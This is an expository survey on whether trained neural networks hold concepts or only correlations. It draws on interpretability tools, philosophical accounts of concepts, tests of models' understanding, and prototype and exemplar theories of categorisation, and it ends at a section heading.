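# Concepts or mere correlations in learned models, and how interpretability could tell them apart

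## What the question asks

An image classifier is a program that labels photographs. One that has learned from ordinary photographs to return "cow" may be responding to cows, or to the grass they usually stand on. Testing it on more ordinary photographs does not show which, because both rules give the right answer nearly every time. Grass is then a proxy for cows, meaning a property that usually accompanies the one of interest and can stand in for it. The general question is whether a trained network can have a concept, such as that of a cow, or only associations like the one between cows and grass. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, provides evidence on this that the labels alone do not.

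*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels a commercial service gave to three pictures of cows. The service labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were about water, sand and the absence of people. A third picture, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are weak evidence, so the researchers also trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the same cameras and 41% of pictures from cameras at other sites in the region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites.

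In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the reason for such failures with a toy example. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It learned position, and did no better than chance once the shapes moved. A test that draws its pictures from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish these three rules, however many pictures it contains.

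A network's failure away from grass doesn't prove that it was relying on grass either. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, by masking parts of a picture and measuring how much the match with a label dropped. CLIP labelled a water ouzel correctly because of the water around it, but called a jaguar a cheetah while responding to the animal itself. The problem persists in newer models. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by asking about objects that a scene suggests but does not contain. On one collection of photographs, where most questions were of this sort, the model with the best score on ordinary questions got 31% wrong, while the best of the 21 candidates got under 18% wrong. On another collection, nearly every model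 coped. Reliance on context therefore varies a good deal by model and by material, and an ordinary accuracy score can hide it.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. For a photograph, the first list might hold the brightness of each pixel. The calculation runs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer's numbers are the answer, for example one score per label. The weights start out random, and nobody writes a rule for recognizing a cow. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answer on each example with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this up to billions of times.

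A language model is a network whose answer is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". Adding a likely token to the text and repeating the step produces whole passages. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its replies.

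A layer's activations are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. Together they form a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Researchers look for meaningful directions in that space. To measure how far an activation vector points in a direction, they multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products. For example, in a layer of two neurons, the activations (3, 4) score 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activations (4, −3) form an arrow of the same length but score 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

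A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, often a direction, that researchers identify with some property of the input. They would call a direction a "furriness" feature, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), if inputs about furry things scored high along it and other inputs scored near zero. This identification can be wrong, because the direction might instead correspond to animals or pets.

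Reading single neurons instead is difficult because a single neuron often seems to respond to several kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The usual explanation is superposition. A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can hold more features than it has neurons, although the features interfere with each other somewhat. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may turn out to be false.

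Three tools will come up repeatedly.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a network's activations. For example, researchers can train a probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects using the activations from many sentences of each kind, then test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, though the model may not use it.

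A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very long list. It learns the list without labelled examples, by reproducing the original vectors under a penalty for using many features at once. People then name each feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, made to see how the output changes. If erasing the information about singular and plural leads a model to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", then the model was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing this information impaired subject-verb agreement.

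A probe starts from a concept the researcher already has, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features first, and researchers name them afterwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that a probe may need its own dataset for each concept, while the study obtained millions of features from a single round of sparse autoencoder training. Searching only for human concepts can also miss what a model uses, because models and people can perform the same task by different means. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it, a cue nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

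### Learning from correlations and recording them

Someone who says that a model "only has correlations" may mean that it learned from statistical associations in its data, which is true and which neither side needs to deny. They may also mean that the trained model contains only a record of those associations. This second claim needs separate evidence, because the same photographs and training procedure could produce one network that responds to cows and another that responds to grass.

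A cleaner case is a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers who analyzed the network found it used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which in effect treats numbers as rotations. The network was trained on sums and their answers, and it learned a procedure for adding. Other networks trained on other tasks may have learned something much closer to a lookup table, so this case shows only that one cannot infer from a network's training method what it learned.

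People often make that inference, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument is that developers train language models to predict the next token, so the models only predict tokens, so they cannot reason, have concepts, or do whatever else is at issue. Millière and Buckner object that this ignores later training, which has other aims, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) illustrates the second mistake with two systems, one for questions about baseball and one for baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact does not explain why the first is good on no-hitters of the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg.

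Millière and Buckner's earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), considers more broadly any argument that infers a missing ability from a low-level description of a system. They observe that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. They allow that such an argument can succeed, but only with evidence that a system fitting the description can't have the ability.

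*Talking about Large Language Models* makes this inference, arguing that a bare language model has no real knowledge because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". The article also contains a stronger argument, which the charge of redescription does not refute. On this argument, belief requires access to a reality against which to check sentences. A bare model lacks that access, so it cannot have beliefs, whatever mechanisms it contains. An encyclopedia likewise contains many facts but has no beliefs. The article concedes that the argument weakens once developers connect a model to tools, cameras or robots.

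Rejecting the fallacy gives no reason to credit models with concepts. To find out whether a model has them, one has to examine the trained system and be clear about what to look for.

### What a concept might be

As a working description, a concept is what a thinker uses to treat different things as the same kind, or as the same individual, and to think about them. The category is the set of things in the world that the concept applies to, so the category for the concept of a cow is the set of cows. There is little agreement beyond that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005, revised 2019) sets out three main accounts of what sort of thing a concept is.

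Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, which are states in the thinker that stand for things and combine into thoughts, somewhat as words combine into sentences. Supporters argue that this view explains how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and how a physical process in a brain can also be a rational train of thought. If they are right, researchers can look for concepts inside a network, and a cow feature is at least a candidate.

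A system can respond to a category without having a concept of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers, who hear "r" and "l" as different categories without needing any representation of those sounds that they could use in deliberate thinking. The same entry separates a concept from the body of information that a person attaches to it. People who think of cows may well think of grass too, so a link between a cow feature and grass does not by itself make the feature a grass feature. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features found so far in language models fall far short of human concepts, which have structure and hierarchy and combine in new ways. But failing to find a representation of a concept would not settle whether a model has that concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that one may sensibly describe a chess computer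 as thinking it good to get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content.

Other philosophers, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, hold that a concept is an ability. Having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued that an inner symbol for cats would need interpreting just as the spoken word does, so positing one explains nothing. On this account, whether a network has a concept depends on its behaviour, and its internal workings at most explain that behaviour.

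The cow problem then becomes one of choosing which behaviour to test. Geirhos and colleagues pass on an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. Controlling for smell was enough to show that they were smelling the paint, without any study of the rats' internal workings. With a large network there are more conditions to control for than anyone can list, but knowing the mechanism can at least suggest which to try. Many philosophers would give internal workings a larger role. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as any adult by looking up every reply in a huge stored list, and Millière and Buckner report a consensus that such a machine would not be intelligent.

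On the remaining account, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet a reader can be surprised to learn this, so the names must present him in different ways. Those ways of presenting him are the concepts. No state of a network or a brain could be a concept in this sense, so the question becomes what it takes to grasp a meaning. "Grasping" is a metaphor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and needs its own explanation.

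*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning arises from conceptual role, which consists in the relations among a system's internal states. It concludes that we cannot determine whether a model has meanings from its architecture, so we have to examine its internal states. Researchers use "meaning" in different senses, however. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) counts five standard positions, which differ partly over whether they credit models with inferential meaning (what follows from what) or with referential meaning (what in the world a word stands for).

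The parties to the dispute mostly refuse to settle it by using three different words, because each account belongs to a larger view of how to study minds. The choice of account changes what a finding about a network shows. A cow feature that passes every test is a possible concept on the first account, but only part of the explanation of one on the abilities account. If concepts are abstract meanings, the feature may be part of what it is to grasp the meaning of "cow".

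Four views of trained networks have emerged from these disagreements. Some writers hold that models have only correlations. Others reply that concepts are themselves statistical, in people too, and amount to summaries or stored examples of a category's members. A third view is that a concept is an internal state defined by what it responds to and what the system does with it. The most demanding view is that concepts must recombine freely, so anyone who can think that the cow is brown and the horse is fast must also be able to think that the horse is brown and the cow is fast. These views differ on several questions that experiments can help answer. One is whether a feature tracks cows or a proxy such as grass. Others are whether the model uses what a probe can read from it, and how much a successful intervention proves. Another is whether the model has one representation that serves across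 wordings, languages and tasks, or a separate one for each.

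## The view that models have only correlations

Sceptics hold that a trained model contains a vast record of correlations but no concepts. Careful sceptics argue for this from what text can teach, how models arrive at their answers, or the mistakes models make. Inferring it from next-token prediction alone would be the redescription fallacy. The three arguments are independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

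### Learning from form alone

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system that learns only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. The paper defines form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to get across, called the communicative intent. Training text contains only forms, so the system has nothing from which to work out how forms connect to intents.

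Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it notices which signals follow which and learns to predict each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send back the kind of praise that usually follows such messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "sticks" with the things they refer to, so it cannot work out what to advise. Bender and Koller argue that it didn't understand the earlier messages either, and that the islander supplied all the meaning in its replies.

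Any current chatbot can give advice about bears. This refutes a prediction someone might draw from the octopus story, but not the argument itself, because a chatbot's training text contains a great deal about bears and the octopus's cable carried nothing about them. The better replies concern the definition of meaning. If meaning includes communicative intent, and intents lie outside the text, the conclusion follows almost at once. On Piantadosi and Hill's account, meaning instead consists in relations among internal states, and text carries plenty of information about how "bear", "attack" and "weapon" relate. The argument would then show that text cannot teach reference, but leave open whether text can teach which claims follow from others.

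There is also evidence that text takes a learner closer to reference than the octopus story suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which a model saw examples linking some words to a simple world, as one might link direction words to positions, and then had to use words that the examples left out. The model succeeded even when the researchers rotated the world so that every word referred to a new direction, but failed when they scrambled the links. Rotation, unlike scrambling, preserves the relations between the words (north is still opposite south). So the model had apparently learned those relations from text and needed only some examples to attach them to a world. Bender and Koller could fairly object that someone still had to supply those examples.

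Their argument covers only systems trained purely on text prediction, and many current models also learn from images. A cow helps to cause a photograph of a cow, which is not generally true of the word "cow". On some theories of reference, this sort of causal link is what matters, which gives a reply to sceptics who might say that pixels are just more form. Part of the worry remains, because training preserves the statistical structure of text but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them, as Matthew Kelly observes in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. A model can therefore write a sentence in the style of an eyewitness report with no witness behind it.

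### Retrieval and interpolation

Setting meaning aside, the simplest sceptical hypothesis about how a model answers a question is that it looks the answer up. Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine of 1981, now usually called Blockhead, works this way. In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, to be rejected only on evidence, much as animal psychologists rule out reflexes before they credit an animal with reasoning.

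The hypothesis is worth testing because networks are very good at memorizing. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of examples, even though researchers had assigned the labels at random and there was no principle to learn. Similarly, a model that was trained on a benchmark's questions may do well on it because it memorized the answers.

But literal retrieval cannot be a complete account of language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a network could store. Millière and Buckner add that researchers have found limits on how much models memorize, and that models demonstrably write text that appears nowhere in their training data.

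A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, meaning they answer new questions by blending stored answers to similar ones. Suppose a learner has seen that 1 goes with 1, 2 with 4 and 3 with 9, and fills the gaps with straight lines. For 2.5 it will answer 6.5, which is close to the correct 6.25. For 10 it will extend the last line and answer 44, but the correct answer is 100. A learner that has discovered the rule, squaring, gets both right. The two learners are therefore much easier to tell apart on questions far outside the training examples than on questions between them.

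Much of the evidence for this view is that models are brittle. Small changes in the wording or structure of a task can ruin their performance, as one would expect if success depended on having seen similar tasks. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do much better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that their accuracy still depends on how probable the correct output is. Someone who has mastered a procedure for reversing a list should be equally accurate whether or not the result is a common sentence.

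Other evidence counts against this view. Millière and Buckner describe models trained on text that researchers had controlled so that every verb stood next to its subject. These models still chose the right verb form in new sentences with many words between subject and verb.

Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on what "similar" means, which is the weakest point of the interpolation argument. The new sentences were unlike the training text as strings of words, but much like it in having singular or plural subjects. A sceptic who can choose the measure of similarity after seeing the result can describe any success as interpolation. And if a model treats sentences as similar when their subjects are both singular or both plural, it has found an abstract property that different sentences share, which is much of what people expect of a concept. Millière and Buckner note that empiricist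 philosophers, including Hume, have thought that flexible copying of abstract patterns could be the basis of rational thought in people too.

AI's new mathematical results are a severe test of the argument. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples.

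No stored answers to these problems existed, so such results refute the retrieval hypothesis and any version of interpolation that requires new answers to closely resemble old ones. The models may still have been combining known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favourite constructions in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him entirely unrelated. He also remarked that mathematicians themselves work by reapplying a few tricks. The results are little evidence about the octopus argument, since number theory doesn't require acquaintance with physical things such as bears or sticks. They also don't show that the model is reliable, since OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and the model made headway on roughly one in eleven.

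### Knowing the definition and failing to use it

People who misunderstand something tend to make consistent mistakes. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Sceptics see no such consistency in language models' mistakes, and take this as a sign that the models lack the concept. Millière and Buckner list a 2023 article by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer among the works that attribute models' abilities to memorization and shallow pattern matching, partly because the models fail spectacularly. The cognitive scientist Timothy Rogers made a related case in a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026). Psychologists have long tested what animals, infants and patients with brain injuries understand. Rogers suggested that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike any of these groups',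 and that the difference may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

The best-known experiment on this is by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by asking why a short exam is a good test of a person. A concept, in their framework, sorts strings of text into valid and invalid ones, where a string might be a definition or an example. Call the correct sorting *f\**, and let *F*ₕ be the set of all the ways in which people actually sort them, mistaken ways included. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that no person with a mistaken sorting could get entirely right:

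$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for every } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A small set of questions, *S*, is enough to test people's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways, *F*ₕ. A model may misunderstand it in ways outside *F*ₕ, so the same questions may not be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, for cases where a model answers these keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong.

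The researchers took the definition of a concept as its keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example under some constraint, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not rhyme. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The published failure rate for judging examples is 55%, but on a scale where 100% means guessing. The models were therefore wrong on about 28% of these questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

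Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models had odd but consistent versions of the concepts. They had each model produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the small reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. So for some models, the problem was not a stable misunderstanding like the haiku miscounting.

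A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well, but its later answers were only slightly better. The post also criticizes the doubled scale and the lack of a human comparison group. The scale is confusing, though the post overcorrects by halving the production and editing figures, which were not doubled. The missing comparison is more serious, because the whole framework rests on a claim about what people can get wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of errors that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make. The critic still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the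 time, and accepts the study as some evidence that models generalize badly.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same design to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on low reasoning settings. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of these puzzles. They were then asked to use the rule in five other ways: writing a program for it, judging whether pairs obeyed it, inventing a new pair, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from a result. The models succeeded at all five on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a new, harder set.

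One of their figures, 21%, is weaker evidence than it sounds. It measures how often a model's program agreed with its answer on another task when the program was right and the answer was wrong. A low number is close to inevitable in those cases, because a correct program is bound to disagree with a wrong answer. A more informative comparison used 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had at first passed in every respect. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and testing one use five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Most of the failures therefore appeared without any change of task, which looks more like general unreliability than a specific gap between stating a rule and using it.

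### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A tired accountant can add a column wrongly and still have the concept of addition, while a student can guess the right answer without having it. A model might likewise have a concept but use it unreliably.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful data on this. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which share a task but differ in names, order or layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. On a single try, the five best models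 were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, the same five passed 86% of families on average.

Passing a family requires sixteen right answers out of sixteen, so a model with an independent 97% chance on each would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The best models beat that figure because their errors cluster on particular questions. One would expect errors to cluster on families if a model lacked the skills those families test, but they cluster much less on families than on questions. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely fail because they lack the underlying capability.

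A sceptic can reply that different models tend to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A shortcut that happens to work on three versions and fail on the fourth would produce this pattern, just as a rule that identifies cows by the grass around them fails for a cow on a beach. About 8% of the wrong answers fit the interpolation argument particularly well, because the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

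Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. A model that reports five mugs when there are four may have good concepts of mugs and number but poor information about the picture. Varying how much a model reasons helps to separate such perceptual errors from others. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's models, its pass rate on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its rate on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The model could evidently do the mathematical and rule-following tasks when allowed enough reasoning, but on the visual tasks more reasoning did little to make up for what it had failed to see.

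These results also support Rogers's claim that models' pattern of successes and failures is unlike ours. People found logical deduction the hardest category, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. On the questions that stayed in the test, people were right 91% of the time on one try, less often than the best models. Nobody asked them to answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. There is also little sign of a fixed set of easy questions that every model gets wrong. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, found 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models got 261 of these right, and only two were missed by nine or more of the models.

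Any failure can be excused by saying that the model has the competence but didn't show it. A good explanation must also identify what interfered, and removing the interference should restore the performance. The "reversal curse" meets this standard. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot supply A when given B, so they can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models easily reverse such facts when the facts are in the prompt, which places the fault in how training stores them rather than in a failure to grasp that the relation runs both ways. Nobody has yet explained the failures on rhyme schemes and sunk costs in this way.

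How much the distinction matters depends on what one takes a concept to be. If a concept is a mental representation, a model either has it or lacks it, and whether the model misuses it is a separate question. If a concept is an ability, having it includes applying it reliably, so a model that applies a concept unreliably partly lacks it.

### What a sceptic would have to find

No discovery inside a model could satisfy a sceptic who accepts Bender and Koller's argument, because on their view the model lacks a connection to things outside it. An internal study could at most show that a model with a camera has some state that depends on the cows in front of it, and not merely on the things that usually appear with cows.

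According to the interpolation argument, a model answers a new question by drawing on stored cases that resemble it. This is a claim about mechanism, so evidence from inside a model can count directly against it. The network that learned to add on a clock face is a counterexample, because researchers found a general procedure inside it. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, researchers traced the ability to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" to 26 components in seven groups, each with its own function. Matthew Kelly cites this as the kind of organization that the phrase "pattern matching" leaves out. A sceptic could accept both findings and still doubt that a large model uses anything similar when it writes about justice or cows, so each concept needs its own evidence.

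To answer the argument from failures, researchers would have to show that a model uses the same internal state to define a concept and to apply it. They could look for a state that is active when the model defines slant rhyme (near-rhyme, as in "worm" and "swarm"), change it, and see whether the model's judgements, examples and corrections all change. If all three changed, and the remaining errors came from somewhere else, such as poor information about how words sound, the model would have the concept but apply it badly. If the definition and the examples came from mechanisms with nothing in common, the model would have a memorized sentence about slant rhyme and a separate, unreliable ability to rhyme, and the sceptic would be right about that concept.

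## The view that concepts are themselves statistical: prototypes and exemplars

Since the 1970s, many psychologists have thought that people's own concepts consist largely of correlations. On this view, someone's concept of a cow is a summary of what cows tend to be like, or a store of remembered cows, and they apply it by judging how similar a new thing is to the summary or to the remembered cows. If this view is right, sceptics cannot show that a network lacks concepts just by showing that it has learned only statistics.

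### Why definitions lost ground

According to the older, classical theory, a concept is a definition. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) gives the example of the concept of a bachelor, which consists of the simpler concepts *not married*, *male* and *adult*. Anything that meets all three conditions is a bachelor, and nothing else is. A single list of conditions explains how people learn a concept (they put the list together), how they classify things (they check them against it) and what the concept refers to (whatever meets all the conditions). The theory also clearly distinguishes concepts from correlations. Even if bachelors eat out more than husbands do, eating out isn't part of the definition of a bachelor.

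But hardly anyone has produced the lists. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. This person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most of us would not call it knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have still not agreed on a replacement after dozens of papers. The definitions may exist and just be hard to state, like the rules of grammar that every speaker follows, but then a theory that relies on them needs other evidence, and the evidence from psychology counted against it.

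According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early experiments mostly used categories with sharp boundaries and strict definitions. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch instead asked people to rate how good an example each item was of its category, for ten categories including fruit, birds and furniture. People found this a reasonable question and gave reliable answers. Typicality also affects speed. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they confirm more quickly that an apple is a fruit. A definition of fruit could be consistent with these results, but it would not explain them, because apples and plums satisfy the definition equally well.

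In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that members of a category seem more typical the more attributes they share with other members, and tested this in six experiments. In the first, people listed the attributes of category members that others had already rated for typicality. Members whose attributes were more widely shared had been rated as more typical, and the correlations were high. Rosch and Mervis also put the idea in terms of cue validity, which is how well an attribute predicts a category. Feathers are an excellent cue to birds, while flight is a weaker one because bats and bees fly too. On this account, typicality reflects correlations in the world that people have picked up. Rosch later cautioned that these principles were not a model of how people's minds process categories, and theories in the following decades tried to provide one.

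A 1977 experiment shows typicality developing as people learn. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan et al., 2026) describes how Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth had 108 participants sort 132 flashcards about fictional people into members of one club, members of another, or neither. Age, education and marital status determined the right answer. The cards included people who differed from a club's typical member in one or two of these respects, but never the typical member. In a later test, participants classified the typical members more accurately than anyone they had studied. Half the participants had read descriptions of the typical members beforehand, but the accuracy ranking was reportedly the same for the other half. Studying a card ten times instead of once made participants more likely to recognize it, but no better at classifying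 it.

### One summary or many examples

The obvious interpretation is that people average the category members they have seen into a prototype, a summary of the category's typical properties, and compare new things with that. In exemplar theory, people instead store individual members, called exemplars, and compare a new thing with all of them. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky generalized an earlier exemplar model by Douglas Medin into the version that dominated the field.

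Both theories need a measure of similarity. The following one comes from Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, who used it for the exemplar model:

$$d_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|, \qquad \eta_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the value of item *i* on feature *k*, which is 0 or 1 in their experiments. The weight *w*ₖ is the share of attention that the learner gives to feature *k*, and the weights add up to 1. The distance *d*ᵢⱼ is the weighted number of features on which items *i* and *j* differ. The similarity *η*ᵢⱼ is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. It falls faster when *c*, the learner's sensitivity to differences, is higher.

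In the exemplar model, the probability that a person puts item *i* in category A rather than B is its total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to the stored members of both:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} \eta_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in A} \eta_{ij} + \sum_{j \in B} \eta_{ij}}$$

A prototype model can use the same rule with each sum reduced to one term, the similarity between the item and the category's prototype.

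Smith and Minda taught students to sort nonsense words into two groups. Each word had six letters, with two possible letters in each position, so a row of six digits can represent it. In one set, 000000 was "gafuzi" and 111111 was "wysero". The groups were:

- **A:** 000000, 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 and 111101
- **B:** 111111, 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 and 000100

The last word in each group is an exception. For example, "wysezo" (111101) belongs with "gafuzi" although it looks much more like "wysero".

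Suppose a learner attends equally to all six letters, so that each mismatch multiplies the similarity by the same number, *s* = e^(−*c*/6). Let *s* be 0.2. The exception 111101 differs from A's prototype, 000000, in five places and from B's prototype, 111111, in one. Its similarities to them are 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and 0.2, so the prototype model gives A a probability of 0.00032 / 0.20032, or about 0.002.

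For the exemplar model, one has to compare 111101 with all fourteen words. Among the members of A, it differs from itself in no places, from four others in four places, and from the remaining two in five and six. In B, it differs from 111111 in one place, from five words in two places and from 000100 in four. The two sums are:

$$A:\; 1 + 4(0.2)^4 + 0.2^5 + 0.2^6 \approx 1.007 \qquad B:\; 0.2 + 5(0.2)^2 + 0.2^4 \approx 0.402$$

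This gives A a probability of about 0.71. Nearly all of A's total comes from the stored copy of the word itself. At *s* = 0.6 the learner distinguishes less sharply between words, so the many members of B that resemble 111101 count for more, and A's probability falls to about 0.39. The table compares the exception with the most typical member of A.

| Probability of answering A | Prototype model, *s* = 0.2 | Exemplar model, *s* = 0.2 | Prototype model, *s* = 0.6 | Exemplar model, *s* = 0.6 |
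|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical word, 000000 | 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Exception, 111101 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Typical words are nearly useless for telling the theories apart because both models get them right, so the exceptions are more informative. A learner who classifies 111101 correctly does something this prototype model can't do at any value of *s*. A learner who gets it wrong could be using either model, since the exemplar model also gets it wrong if *s* is high enough. But with equal attention to each letter, the exemplar model's probability of classifying the exception correctly never falls below about 0.39, whatever the value of *s*. A learner who nearly always gets the exception wrong and the typical word right therefore fits the prototype model much better.

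The clubs experiment, by contrast, does not distinguish between the theories. If 000000 had never appeared in training, the exemplar model with *s* = 0.2 would still assign it to A with a probability of 0.83, because it is so close to five of the stored words. Nosofsky and Johansen make the general point that a prototype resembles many stored members, whereas any one member may be very similar only to itself.

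### From prototypes to exemplars

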